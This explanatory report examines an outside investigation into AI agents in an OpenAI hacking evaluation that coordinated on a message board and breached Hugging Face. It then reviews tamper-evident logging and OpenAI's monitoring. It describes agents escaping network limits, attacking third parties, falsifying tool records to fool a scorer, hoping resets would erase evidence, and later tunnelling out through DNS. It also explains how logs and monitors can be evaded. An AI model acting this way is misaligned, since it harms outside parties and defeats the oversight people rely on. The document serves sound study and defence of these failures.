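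The investigators instead looked for moments when an agent had seen the real time, for example because it ran a command that prints the date or received a dated response from a web server. They then spread the steps between two such moments evenly. If step *n*₁ happened at time *t*₁ and step *n*₂ at time *t*₂, the estimated time of a step *n* between them is

*t* = *t*₁ + (*t*₂ − *t*₁)(*n* − *n*₁) / (*n*₂ − *n*₁).

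Suppose an agent saw that it was 14:00 at step 100 and 14:30 at step 160. Step 120 is a third of the way between them, so its estimated time is 14:10. But if a single command at step 110 took 25 minutes, step 120 happened at about 14:27. The method also partly depended on the incident itself, since agents often saw the date only because they had internet access they were not supposed to have.

The investigators tested the estimates by hiding known times and predicting each one from its neighbours. Across about 139,000 predictions, the median error was 12 seconds, 99.8% were within five minutes, and the worst was off by about nine hours. The test overstates the method's accuracy because known times tend to cluster, so the hidden time usually had close neighbours.

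OpenAI then retrieved exact times for 20 actions. Ten were moments when the agent had seen the time, and the investigators' times for these were accurate to within a few seconds. The other ten fell between such moments, and their interpolated times were accurate to within a few minutes. Only these ten test the interpolation, and they are a small sample. If one in five interpolated times were badly wrong, a sample of ten would still include no bad ones about 11% of the time. None of the ten came from the very start or end of a transcript, where METR warns that estimates may be off by hours.

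The estimates are good enough to establish the order of events over several days, but not to determine which of two events close together in time came first. For example, one transcript appeared to contain a falsified record from before the message board existed. METR suspects a wrong time, steps in the wrong order or a false detection. Since OpenAI could retrieve 20 exact times, the information evidently existed somewhere. Storing it with each action would have spared the investigators from estimating the times.

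Some activity was missing from the transcripts because each agent worked in a container, an isolated computing environment, that sometimes reset to an earlier state. A reset erased the recent part of the transcript and the agent's memory of it, but not the messages the agent had already posted. One agent noted in its reasoning that it saw messages it had sent but didn't remember sending.

The investigators estimated how much the resets had erased. They assumed that the other resets were similar to those whose length they could measure fairly confidently, which gave 7.5% of the agents' running time after the agents found the board. They considered this too high as a measure of lost activity and settled on 3% to 4%. OpenAI redacted the reasons, so readers can't check an adjustment that roughly halves the figure.

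The investigators saw no sign that any agent deliberately caused a reset, though some agents hoped that one would remove incriminating parts of their transcripts. Resets also make this finding less certain, because a successful attempt would have erased part of the evidence for itself. METR is still relatively confident in the finding because the surviving records show a long history of failed attempts by the agents.

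An unknown share of transcripts also end too early. In one case, a script that an agent had started was still posting messages about three and a half hours after the agent's transcript stopped. A large fraction of the agents on the board stopped running at about 01:30 on July 12, and all eleven agents that the analysis identified as leading coordinators of the attack had stopped by early that day. METR thinks an external process probably killed them but doesn't know, and it didn't examine the final steps of those runs.

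The longest gap in the records came from a security fix. Agents had already used the repository to communicate in June, and heavy traffic from them caused an outage on July 4. On July 6 OpenAI switched to a fresh copy, which OpenAI says wiped every message left on the old one. Replacing a compromised system quickly is sensible, but copying it first would have preserved the evidence. More than half of the period under investigation, June 26 to July 13, falls on or before the day of the wipe. The investigators saw one transcript from that part of the period and otherwise had only OpenAI's assurance that nothing critical was missing.

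### How the choice of transcripts changed the findings

On the first visit, OpenAI gave the investigators about 80 transcripts and then about 200 more. It had found these by searching for signs of intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face's web address or of the vulnerabilities that agents used.

A selection like this is useful for studying how an attack worked, but not for measuring how common it was. If OpenAI picks transcripts because they contain signs of an attack, most of the agents in them will be attackers, whatever the share of attackers among all agents. The set can also miss an agent that gave orders or supplied tools without leaving any of the expected signs.

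To estimate how much was missing from their transcripts, the investigators took 100 random messages from the board. Fifteen concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the investigators could find the author of only three of those in the transcripts, which is compatible with a true share of about 7% to 45%. OpenAI searched for the same 15 more thoroughly and found the authors of six. It then repeated the test on around 300 messages that were clearly about the attack and traced 25% of them, which gives a range of about 20% to 30%. Allowing for some missed matches, the investigators' first set of transcripts contained roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

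The draft that the investigators submitted on August 7 described this as a limitation. OpenAI then invited them back and gave them 1,196 transcripts, some of which they already had. This time the selection was a plain text match for the location of the message board, applied to all ExploitGym runs by the two main models between July 7 and 13. One of these models, an unreleased internal model, produced 1,074 of the transcripts, and the other, GPT-5.6 Sol, produced 122.

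| | First set | Later set |
|---|---|---|
| Transcripts | About 285 | 1,196 |
| Selected by | Searches for signs of intrusion | Text match for the message board's location |
| Coverage | Roughly 30% of activity related to the attack | With the first set, a bit over 90% of activity on the board |
| Suited to | Studying how particular agents took part | Estimating what share took part, and following orders from one agent to another |

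Using the later set, the investigators calculated that over 90% of the 533 agents already active on the board quickly joined the attack. They could not have calculated this from the first set, because OpenAI had chosen it partly based on which agents had participated. The investigators found the falsified tool records only on this third visit, partly because they ran a new search; an earlier search for deception had missed the records.

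The text match also misses any agent that communicated only through other channels. Agents used several such channels, including other parts of the repository and outside services. OpenAI estimates that the main board held at least 95% of unsanctioned communication through the repository. METR found this estimate consistent with its own understanding but did not investigate it carefully.

### Tracing 100 messages to their authors

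To test the combined set, the investigators randomly drew 100 new messages posted between July 7 and 13, excluding files. An AI agent then searched the transcripts for the exact action that posted each message.

| Result of the search | Messages |
|---|---|
| Found the agent and the action | 93 |
| Found the likely agent, but its transcript ends before the message | 3 |
| Found the agent, but a reset had erased the action | 2 |
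| Found the likely agent, but not the action, for unknown reasons | 1 |
| Found an agent that probably wrote a script that posted the message | 1 |
| Found no agent | 1 |

The table's rows add up to 101 messages, but the report's text accounts for 100: 93 traced to an action, six traced only to an agent, and one untraced. The table may count one message twice, since METR describes one of the three late messages as the output of a background script. The discrepancy is too small to affect the conclusions.

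The test supports two separate estimates. The investigators found the action for 93 messages, so they conclude that the records capture a bit over 90% of activity on the board. They found at least the likely agent for 99, so they conclude that the agents in the set were responsible for well over 95%. The report gives no margin of error for either figure. A standard choice for a sample like this is the Wilson interval,

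(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*),

where *p* is the share found, *n* is the sample size and *z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence. For 93 out of 100, it runs from about 86% to 97%. For 99 out of 100, it runs from just under 95% to 99.8%. The sample alone therefore doesn't quite establish "well over 95%", and the records could be missing as much as a seventh of the activity. The separate estimate of losses from resets makes the higher end of that gap less likely. If resets erased 3% to 4% and early endings removed a few per cent more, about 93% is what one would expect to find.

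The test counts messages, not agents, so it is weak evidence about agents that posted rarely. Suppose 1,000 agents posted 60 messages each and 200 others posted one each. A set that lacked those 200 would be missing a sixth of the agents but would still account for 99.7% of the messages. An agent that read the board but never posted can't appear in the sample.

### Falsified tool records

At least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the set, contain falsified tool records, in which the command or result shown differs from what happened. All the cases the investigators found were small, easily recognised tests, such as one whose recorded result was "SPOOFTEST".

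The figure of 96 is a minimum, because the automated search by GPT-5.6 Sol that produced it missed several cases the investigators already knew about, including one by the agent that started the message board. The investigators don't estimate what share of the affected transcripts the search found. The true number would be 120 if it found 80% of them, and 192, or about 15% of the set, if it found half. Running the search on transcripts with known falsifications would show more clearly how reliable it is.

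Many more agents considered tampering than succeeded at it. The same kind of search found clear interest in tampering among at least 20% of the agents, while earlier searches with looser criteria gave a figure of around 50%.

The agents falsified records because they believed the scorer would check their transcripts and reject a flag obtained in the wrong way. They had worked out within hours how to produce the correct flags. OpenAI's version of the test had no such transcript check. In the cases the investigators saw, the agents reasoned about tampering in order to get past the automated scorer, not to deceive people. A developer that uses transcripts to grade or reward agents should expect some agents to have a motive to alter them, and the same transcripts may later be needed as evidence.

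Agents often edited or deleted log files inside their own containers, but this didn't affect OpenAI's transcripts, which were produced by a different mechanism and stored elsewhere. The investigators found no case in which an agent changed an earlier entry in those transcripts by July 13. The transcripts still contained falsified tool records because agents could interfere with a result before it was recorded. Cryptographic protection would not have helped, since it can show that an entry hasn't changed since it was written, but not that the entry was true.

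The chain of thought was more dependable here. A search for agents manipulating their own reasoning to fool the scorer found no examples, and many agents openly discussed their tests in their reasoning. METR suggests this may be because OpenAI tries to avoid training on chains of thought, so agents had no reason to expect a scorer to read them. Later agents may have learned to expect this, which could make their reasoning less reliable as evidence for investigators.

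Records that an agent can reach are weak evidence of what that agent did. This applies to the message board, because agents had administrator access to a cluster that ran the repository by July 19, and OpenAI didn't copy the board until July 20. The investigators think it unlikely that agents altered the board significantly, because every attempt to delete messages that they saw had failed and agents had little to gain from altering it. But they couldn't check, because they had no transcripts from the last days before the copy.

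METR also argues that if agents had carried out a large, well-hidden falsification, there would probably be moderately severe cases too, and it found none. This argument is reasonable, but the search tended to miss complicated cases, and moderately severe ones would presumably be more complicated than simple tests.

Agreement between records kept by different parties is stronger evidence. The transcripts show agents losing access to Hugging Face's systems on July 13, the day Hugging Face reports cutting them off. This check isn't perfect, because the agents had also broken into Hugging Face's infrastructure. Recording an agent's actions independently, as in *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents*, would help in cases like these only if the recording programs ran somewhere the agent could not alter them.

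### Analysis by the model under investigation

Nobody could have read all this material in six days, since one transcript of 5 million tokens would take a person about 250 hours at 250 words a minute. The investigators therefore delegated most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, using roughly $400,000 of model access, or about $300 per transcript. They also had to ask OpenAI to raise their rate limit from 40 million tokens a minute to 180 million and later 400 million. If transcripts averaged 5 million tokens, one pass through all 1,300 would take nearly three hours at the first limit and 16 minutes at the last. They made twelve such passes, each looking for a different behaviour.

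The transcripts were full of hacking, so OpenAI's safety classifiers, which are meant to stop people from using the model for cyberattacks, at first interfered with the analysis. A safety filter can similarly refuse a request from auto mode's classifier. OpenAI gave the investigators a version of the model without the safety classifiers, which METR calls crucial to the work. Without the developer's help, an outside investigator might have been unable to analyse the transcripts with that model.

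The analysing agents made mistakes that people were slow to notice. One overlooked a large amount of data when preparing an early chart. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. A classifier was so poor at separating attempts to tamper with logs from attempts to trick the scorer that the investigators merged the two categories in their charts.

The analysing agents also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents they were reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious code change to Hugging Face under an innocent description, and the analysing agent's account didn't make clear that this was deceptive. The investigators asked another agent to review the case. It suggested that the first analysing agent might have overstated how concerning the behaviour was, because other agents on the board had approved the change.

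About 5% of the agents in the attack were running GPT-5.6 Sol itself. The investigators noticed no lies in its analysis but are not confident that they would have noticed any. Giving a sample of the transcripts to a model from another developer would have been a useful check, at least for biases that the two models don't share.

A shortage of human time caused problems even where the software worked. The agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, and the investigators did not have time to absorb much of the output from several searches. Their own records also have gaps. They no longer recall some of the searches from the first visit, lost track of which agent wrote one passage they cite, and did not get to inspect the exact context one classifier received when it sorted messages by project.

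### The dispute over independence

OpenAI set the dates the investigation could cover and agreed on a list of seven questions with the investigators. The questions concerned what the agents did, how they reasoned and whether they cooperated or concealed their actions. The investigation did not cover the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the causes of the behaviour in training, agents' earlier use of message boards in training from May onwards, or the compromise of OpenAI's own systems that continued after July 13.

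In late July, before the investigation began, METR published a list of what it thought outside investigators need after a serious incident. The table compares that list, as The Decoder reported it, with what the investigators in this case received.

| Access METR had called for | Access it got |
|---|---|
| Ability to run every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol only, because OpenAI had deactivated the internal model that made up about 95% of the agents involved |
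| Complete transcripts or environments | About 1,300 transcripts, nearly complete for July 7 to 13 |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations in some depth with nine researchers |
| Searches of training data for similar incidents | Not covered, since causes in training were out of scope |

Without the internal model, the investigators couldn't rerun it under changed conditions to test, for example, whether it would still have attacked Hugging Face if its task had been solvable. The model's exact instructions are also not public. METR summarises them, and Forlini notes that OpenAI's report leaves out the specific prompt.

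OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the report, apart from a general description of its scope and terms. It limited direct quotations from chains of thought to thirty, down from over a hundred in the private version, so the published report paraphrases many of them. According to a statement at the top of the report, OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions except where the text notes it.

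Critics object that a company under investigation shouldn't choose the period, approve the questions and edit the report, and that no other industry would call such a report independent. They add that the investigators depend on OpenAI's goodwill for access to the next incident. OpenAI didn't pay for the work, but it supplied the $400,000 of model access for free. Some critics want the law to require outside investigations after severe incidents, with a neutral body having editorial control.

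METR defends the arrangement as an excellent precedent. Developers currently share such information by choice, and the investigators didn't want to discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in. They acknowledge that this concern affected their judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction, but stand by their substantive claims. The admission is useful, but readers still can't tell which passages would otherwise have been blunter.

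METR's terms with OpenAI were somewhat more open in 2026 than in an earlier review. When METR (2025) assessed OpenAI's tests of its open model gpt-oss-120b, it worked under a nondisclosure agreement and had to submit its post to OpenAI for approval. In 2026 it could describe the terms and mark redactions. The exchange over drafts also improved the evidence, because OpenAI provided the fuller set of transcripts after the investigators wrote that theirs covered only a minority of the relevant activity.

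The restrictions on scope seem more damaging than the redactions. The investigators could test whether the transcripts were complete, find falsified records and report results embarrassing to OpenAI. But they couldn't examine why OpenAI's monitoring had failed to stop the attack, or whether the agents' behaviour was part of a wider pattern. On those questions, the public mainly has OpenAI's own account, which the investigators didn't see before publication and weren't allowed to verify.

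## Tamper-evident logs for agents

An investigator who receives a company's stored transcripts usually can't tell whether someone has edited them. A tamper-evident log makes such edits detectable. Several designs from 2026 apply the idea to AI agents, mostly using methods from the 1990s. *NovaFabric* (2026), a system that seals records of agent runs, traces the basic technique to Haber and Stornetta's work on time-stamping documents.

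### A log with three entries

Suppose a monitor blocks a command that deletes remote branches, but a bug lets it run anyway. Each log entry stores a hash computed from both its own text and the previous entry's hash. The hashes below are invented and much shorter than real ones.

| Entry | Text | Previous hash | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Monitor's verdict on deleting remote branches: block | 0000 | 7c1e |
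| 2 | Delete command ran | 7c1e | b402 |
| 3 | Session ended | b402 | 59af |

In general, entry *e*ᵢ has the hash

*h*ᵢ = *H*(*e*ᵢ ‖ *h*ᵢ₋₁),

where *H* is the hash function and ‖ joins two pieces of text.

An engineer who wants to hide the bug changes "block" to "allow" in entry 1. The new text hashes to, say, e93d, but entry 2 still contains the original hash, 7c1e, so anyone who recomputes the chain finds a break. If the engineer corrects the value in entry 2, entry 2's hash changes and the break moves to entry 3.

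But the engineer can keep going and recompute all three hashes, which makes the log a valid chain again. A computer can do this for thousands of entries in well under a second. Deleting entry 3 is even easier, because no later entry refers to it.

### Publishing the latest hash and erasing old keys

The rebuilt chain ends in a different value from 59af. If someone had copied 59af to a place the engineer couldn't change, such as a customer's records or a public time-stamping service, the mismatch would reveal the edit. This copy is called an outside anchor. *aiAuthZ* (2026), which checks agents' tool calls from a separate machine, can supply its latest hash for this purpose. According to its documentation, only comparison with an outside copy can catch a privileged user who rewrites the whole table.

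An anchor covers only the entries that existed when someone published it. If a company publishes a hash every hour, an intruder can still rewrite anything written since the last one.

Another method uses secret keys that change with every entry. The logging machine computes a keyed hash of entry *i* with key *k*ᵢ, derives the next key as

*k*ᵢ₊₁ = *F*(*k*ᵢ),

and erases *k*ᵢ. *F* is easy to compute but impractical to reverse. An intruder who takes over the machine after entry 3 finds only *k*₄, and can't work back to *k*₁ to forge a new version of entry 1. Bellare and Yee called this property forward integrity in 1997. Schneier and Kelsey (1999), in *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics*, describe a cheap method that also stops the intruder from reading entries made before the break-in.

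Whoever checks the log needs the first key, and anyone with that key can forge the whole log. Erasing keys therefore protects better against an intruder or an agent than against the company that runs the log. An intruder can also cut off the end of the log, and the person checking it will notice only if they know where it should end.

### Agent Flight Recorder

*Agent Flight Recorder* combines a hash chain with external anchors and measures both. The recorder intercepts tool calls at the gateway between the agent and its tools. Each event includes the proposed action and its effects, the verdicts of any guardrails, the policy version, any human approval and the exact command that ran. It also identifies the sources the agent had read and the versions of the code.

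The recorder groups events into batches, with 100 events per batch in the main tests. It hashes the events in pairs, then hashes pairs of those hashes, and so on until one value is left, the root of what is called a Merkle tree. To prove that an event belongs to a batch of 100, an operator supplies seven other hashes instead of the other 99 events. The saving grows with the size of the log. *Right to History* (2026) reports that Crosby and Wallach showed that a log of 80 million events needs a proof of only 3 kilobytes.

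The recorder then links each batch to the one before. If *M*ₜ is the root of batch *t*, the value it publishes is

*R*ₜ = *H*(*M*ₜ ‖ *R*ₜ₋₁).

This 32-byte value goes on a public blockchain with a reference to the previous one. The events stay with the operator, who can encrypt each event with a separate key and give an auditor the keys for only the disputed events.

The full system took a median of 48 microseconds and stored 512 bytes per event, compared with 20 microseconds and 272 bytes for a plain log. About one event in a hundred took roughly 30 milliseconds because it completed a batch and the recorder had to sign a blockchain transaction. A real deployment could do the signing in the background. This overhead is small compared with that of a tool call that reads a file or contacts a server.

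Anchoring 100,000 events in batches of 100 would cost a projected $2.30 or so on a network built on top of Ethereum and $6,885 on Ethereum itself, based on 100 test-network transactions and assumed fees. At one event per second, someone could rewrite up to 100 seconds of activity before it is anchored. Batches of ten would reduce this to ten seconds but raise the cost on the cheaper network to about $23.

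To test detection, the researchers tampered with a synthetic log of 10,000 events at ten positions, including the last two.

| Change to the log | Hash chain only | Chain and batches | Chain, batches and outside anchors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit an entry | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Delete an entry | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Swap two entries | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Present a different version of events from some point on | 0% | 0% | 100% |

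The chain alone missed edits and deletions only when they affected the final entry, for the same reason that the engineer could delete entry 3. The batches caught these changes because the tree already included the final entry's hash.

The first three rows probably describe a careless attacker. If the attacker had recomputed the later hashes, a chain alone would have detected none of the edits instead of 90%. The last row is closer to the engineer who rebuilds the log, and only the outside anchors worked in that case. If the operator loses the stored events, the anchors can't recover them and prove only that a record existed, not what was in it.

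The researchers compared five kinds of anchor in theory but tested only the blockchain. They consider a blockchain worthwhile when organisations in a dispute have not agreed in advance on a neutral party. For internal audits, they say hash chains on write-once storage are enough.

Much of the everyday benefit of these logs may come from their named fields rather than their cryptography. In one simulated incident, a text search of the plain log for a particular guardrail decision returned 79 matches, only one of them relevant, while a lookup by field returned only the relevant one. The researchers designed both the incidents and the queries, so the gap may be smaller in practice.

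### Audit trails and append-only storage

Ojewale and colleagues built a simpler system, a small Python library that writes a hash-chained text file. It records events across a model's life cycle, including training runs, dataset registrations and deployments. Managers can use a command-line tool to add approvals, or waivers of normal controls, with their reasons. For a monitor, the log could show who approved a new parser and when it went live, which a log of tool calls wouldn't.

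The library is a proof of concept, and Ojewale and colleagues published no measurements of its overhead or how well it detects tampering. They write that an auditor can replay the chain to confirm that nobody has altered or truncated the log. The claim about truncation is too strong, as the missed final entries in *Agent Flight Recorder* show. A chain with its last ten entries removed still verifies, unless the auditor has the latest hash or the number of entries from another source. They do suggest outside anchors and write-once storage for stronger deployments.

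Append-only storage is the simplest of these protections. The pipeline sends each entry to a separate service that accepts new entries but does not allow existing ones to be changed or deleted. The agent has no other access to the service, so it cannot edit the log, whereas a hash chain only reveals an edit afterwards.

Separating the log from the agent matters because agents' own file restrictions can be weak. Pirch and colleagues found that all four popular agents they examined enforce file access restrictions at the same privilege level at which they process input. An attacker who uses hostile text to take control of such an agent might also get past the rules that protect a log on the same machine.

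An administrator may still be able to replace an entire append-only store. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) points out that outsiders still have to trust the operator of any append-only log that an organisation runs within its own systems. A team mainly worried about its agents could reasonably start with append-only storage and add an outside anchor once customers or regulators need to check the log.

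### False entries in a valid chain

A hash chain protects whatever the software wrote, even if it is false. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) added a hash chain to the coding agent aider's own record, then made aider write false records. The chain verified in all 28 runs, including 14 in which aider left out the model's reply and 14 in which it added a sentence the model had never produced.

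The remedy is to record events at more than one point. Dai and colleagues kept a second log outside the agent program. This log captured the traffic between the program and the model, every process started, and every file changed. They then compared the two records. Text found only in the outside log indicated an omission, and text found only in the agent's record indicated an addition or change. The comparison exposed all 28 false records.

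A second record doesn't help if both records receive the same false data. The researchers built a harder case in which the program changed a failing test result into a passing one before either the model or the agent's record received it. The log of model traffic therefore contained the false result too. But the log of processes had the test's exit code, a number that indicates success or failure, which exposed the change in all 11 runs where there was a failure to hide and raised no false alarms in 14 control runs. The falsified tool records in the Hugging Face incident were a similar problem.

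A log entry recording human approval may not show what the person approved. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, describes a hypothetical firm that says a person approves every external email. The agent's log contains a confirmation from its chat window for one email, but the separate server that issues permissions has no permission covering it. The confirmation may be a genuine record of a click, but it doesn't show that anyone authorised that recipient and that attachment, as the firm's policy required. The design of *Agent Flight Recorder* calls for a signed approval tied to the specific action, which would show whether the email was authorised if the agent couldn't create the signature itself.

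### Events missing from the log

In another part of Zhao's case, the agent's signed, hash-chained log passes verification. It lists three external emails with attachments, but the mail gateway delivered four from the agent's account. The agent may have sent the fourth by an unlogged route, the log may have lost an entry, or a person may have used the same account. Zhao does not decide among these explanations until another record, such as the gateway's note of which program connected, identifies the sender.

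Better cryptography can't prove that an agent logged every action. Imagine two histories that are identical except that in one the agent also takes a forbidden action and doesn't log it. The agent's log is the same in both, and so are its signatures, hashes and outside anchors. Any rule that reads only this log must give the same answer in both histories, so it can never safely conclude that the agent followed the policy. Finding a violation is easier because it takes only one action that demonstrably broke the policy.

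Sequence numbers can reveal some missing entries. *aiAuthZ* numbers every row, and its verification tool reports gaps separately from altered text. But if the recorder assigns numbers as events arrive, the three logged emails are numbered 1, 2 and 3, with no gap. The numbers have to be assigned earlier. If a pipeline numbers each action before sending it to the monitor, a log that jumps from 41 to 43 shows that action 42 is missing. An action that never went through the pipeline still gets no number, so its absence leaves no gap.

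For those actions, an investigator needs to compare the agent's record with one from the network. Comparing the two has also revealed unintended losses. SWE-agent, a widely used coding agent, accepts one tool call at a time. If the model sends three in one reply, the program rejects the reply and saves neither the reply nor the rejection. In one set of 28 ordinary runs, Dai and colleagues found that SWE-agent had rejected replies in 19, for this or one other reason, though the saved records looked complete.

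On unfamiliar records, with the rules fixed before the runs began, the comparison with the outside log found 64 of 66 deliberate alterations, and the check for added or changed text flagged none of 84 unaltered records. The best AI model working without the outside log noticed about half of the alterations, though it read a different set of records. In the runs with fixed rules, the agents could reach the model only through the logging software, and the model provider's copies of all 708 calls matched the outside log exactly.

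The comparison needs some tuning for each record format. In an earlier test with five formats, it flagged 37 of 115 unaltered records until the researchers added exemptions, some of which they wrote after reading the records. The tasks were also much shorter than the runs in the Hugging Face incident, lasting at most seven minutes.

A gateway can record only what passes through it, so the operator has to block other routes. *Agent Flight Recorder* suggests, but does not implement, running the gateway on hardware that can prove which code it is executing, so outsiders could check that nobody had disabled the recording.

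### Verdicts that don't match the raw answer

A parsing error can also pass every integrity check. Suppose the monitor returns "UNSAFE", the parser extracts "SAFE" and the log stores "allow". The hash covers "allow", the anchor confirms the hash, and the gateway's record confirms that the command ran. *Agent Flight Recorder* would preserve the guardrail's verdict and the policy version, but its fields don't include the raw output from which the verdict was parsed.

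The pipeline should hash the stored raw output and include that hash in the chained entry, along with the parser version, the verdict and the action taken. If the pipeline anchored the entry at the time, an auditor who later reruns the parser on the stored text can use the hash to confirm that nobody has replaced the text since.

A one-word answer is easy to guess from its hash, so the pipeline should add a long random string to the text before hashing and store the two together. An operator legally required to delete personal data can erase both without breaking the chain, much as *aiAuthZ* erases old content but keeps its hashes.

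The hash is useful only if it covers the monitor's original answer. If the pipeline trims the answer or removes formatting before hashing it, an auditor will be checking the wrong text. Logging software placed between the pipeline and the monitor's model, like the outside log in *Hearsay*, would capture the answer before the pipeline could change it. It would also count calls to the monitor independently, and an auditor could compare that count with the tool gateway's record to find actions that ran without a check.

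## How OpenAI and Anthropic searched stored runs for what monitoring had missed

An action can also go unchecked because nobody has connected a monitor to that kind of work. OpenAI and Anthropic both had such gaps in 2026, and both later searched stored transcripts to find out what their agents had done.

### The monitor for OpenAI's own coding agents

In March 2026, OpenAI described how it monitors the coding agents that its employees use. The monitor, GPT-5.4 Thinking, was one of OpenAI's most powerful models at the time. It read everything the agent had seen and done, including tool calls and chains of thought. OpenAI sent the more serious cases to people within 30 minutes.

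The monitor caught agents encoding commands to get past other monitors, calling other versions of themselves to avoid restrictions, and trying to upload files to the public internet. In one session, an automated script asked an agent for the time hundreds of times, and the agent began replying with instructions to delete the user's login keys. OpenAI considered this extreme confusion rather than a serious attack, and had found no real case of sabotage or scheming.

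Employees sometimes report bad behaviour themselves, and OpenAI used their reports to check the monitor. The monitor had flagged every case that employees reported, along with others that they hadn't. How much this shows depends on the number of reports. If a monitor catches all of *n* independent cases, the lowest recall compatible with that result at 95% confidence is

0.05^(1/*n*),

which is 74% for 10 cases and 94% for 50. The reports aren't a random sample either. Employees report what they notice, so an agent that hid its behaviour well enough to fool them would not appear in the check.

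Critics raised a similar objection and asked for tests with attacks built to evade the monitor. A member of the monitoring team replied that models currently seem unable to control their chains of thought, so the monitor should see them planning such an attack. Critics also doubted that a model should monitor agents running on the same model, since the two might collude. The reply was that OpenAI reads each run several times with different monitors, including older models.

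OpenAI said the monitor covered 99.9% of internal coding traffic, with most of the rest coming from bespoke or local setups. Coverage is the share of traffic the monitor reads, not the share of misbehaviour it catches. If 100 sessions in a million contained serious misbehaviour and the monitor recognised 80% of the cases it read, it would miss about 20. The unmonitored 0.1% of sessions would contain only 0.1 cases on average, unless misbehaviour was concentrated there.

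The figure also counted only traffic from coding agents, not from the evaluations and training runs in which OpenAI's researchers give models tools. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) confirms that the company's chain-of-thought monitors did not run on the evaluations behind the July attack. It also describes the earlier coverage more loosely, as "a significant majority" of internal coding use and "many" of the frontier training runs. To know what a coverage figure leaves out, an auditor would need a list of every place where agents run, including those with no monitor.

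### Signs in May and an alert in June

People and ordinary security tools did notice some of the agents' activity before the attack. The table shows four signs described in OpenAI's August 2026 technical report. The repository is the one agents used as a message board.

| Date | Sign | Response that OpenAI describes |
|---|---|---|
| About May 26 | An internal team saw an agent using the message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | None |
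| June 27 | A security tool reported a port sweep, a search across machines for services that accept connections | Responders traced it to ExploitGym; on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to stop |
| July 5 | An alert followed the repository's failure, and responders found signs of an intruder with administrator access | Responders took the repository offline, revoked credentials and rebuilt it; evaluations resumed on July 7 |
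| July 19 | The security tool reported unusual calls involving the repository's identities | Responders began stopping the evaluation about five and a half hours later |

The record is thinnest for late May. Agents had been leaving notes since May 12, when one asked for a missing file, and by May 26 they were using the repository to fetch pages from the internet. OpenAI doesn't name the team that saw this or describe whom it told in either of its accounts.

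The June alert is more troubling because the investigation succeeded. Two weeks before the breach, responders had established that agents were using the repository both as a message board and as a route into the network. OpenAI doesn't say why the on-call staff let the run continue. They may have thought that port sweeps were normal in a hacking test, or that the sandbox would contain the agents.

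The responders' findings also did not reach the leaders responsible for incident response. OpenAI says that on July 5, eight days later, those leaders did not know about the message board or understand its significance. They treated the compromised repository as a security problem and fixed the flaw they had found. By July 8, agents had found another flaw and built a new board.

A useful alert record would therefore include who reviewed the alert, what they read, what they decided and why, with links to earlier alerts about the same system. Ojewale and colleagues' audit library can already record waivers of normal controls and the reasons for them, and a decision to let a flagged run continue is much like such a waiver.

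OpenAI's technical report concludes that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", while its accompanying post uses "should have". OpenAI also says in the report that it preserved the old repository's storage before the rebuild, contrary to the impression left by the outside investigation. If so, the messages from May and June may still exist, although METR's investigators didn't have them.

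On July 19, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the security tool's sensors. OpenAI doesn't report that agents used these credentials. Still, after that date, a lack of alerts from the tool was weaker evidence that nothing had happened.

### Would the newer monitor have caught the attack?

OpenAI claims that its current chain-of-thought monitoring would have paged the security team "more than a day before models breached Hugging Face systems". To support this claim, OpenAI needed transcripts to replay through the monitoring, because no monitor had already produced an output that it could rescore.

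A replay has to hide the future from the monitor. If the stored run consists of steps *x*₁, *x*₂ and so on, the monitor *M* should read the run up to each step in turn, and the alarm comes at

*τ* = min{*t* : *M*(*x*₁, …, *x*ₜ) = alert}.

The warning time is the gap between step *τ* and the breach. A monitor that read the whole run at once could use later steps to recognise that an early step only looked innocent, which a live monitor couldn't do.

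OpenAI doesn't identify the transcripts it replayed, explain whether the monitor processed them step by step, or give a false-alarm rate in either document. "More than a day" is also imprecise. Agents regained internet access at 00:06 UTC on July 8, and a Hugging Face server first disclosed its credentials to them at 04:38 on July 11, so an alarm at any time in the first two days would fit the claim. By 08:30 on July 9, agents were running commands in an application that belonged to a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company, so a later alarm might have protected Hugging Face but not that customer.

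The missing false-alarm rate matters more. If a week of evaluations includes 30,000 runs, a monitor with a 0.01% false-alarm rate would wrongly page staff three times, while one with a 5% rate would do so 1,500 times, or about once every seven minutes. Both could have caught the attack in replay, but staff would soon stop taking the second one seriously. False alarms are especially likely on ExploitGym because every agent is told to hack something, so the monitor has to distinguish the permitted target from everything else.

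OpenAI also tuned the monitor with knowledge of the incident, and says it specifically improved recall for the types of behaviour that had occurred. A good result on the same incident would therefore show that the monitor had learned to catch that behaviour, but not how well it would do on a new incident.

The claim is still plausible, because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. One reasoned, "We’re attacking third-party HF using leaked token, potentially outside intended scope." A monitor would not need much tuning to flag that. OpenAI could settle the matter by replaying a version of the monitor from before July, step by step, over all the ExploitGym runs and a sample of ordinary evaluations, and publishing the number of alarms in each group.

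OpenAI separately replayed runs from the incident through auto-review, a system in its coding product that checks an agent's riskier tool calls before they run. In preliminary experiments on an unspecified set of these runs, OpenAI found that auto-review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run. Because auto-review can block an action, the stored transcript doesn't show what the agent would have done after the first block. Correcting an approver's verdict in Inspect has the same limit.

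On September 20, an agent in a training run got around network restrictions while trying to identify the author of a blog post. It used DNS, the system that translates website names into addresses, to reach a public chatbot. According to Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI*, the new monitoring detected this after about 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. The run nevertheless continued for about two and a half hours.

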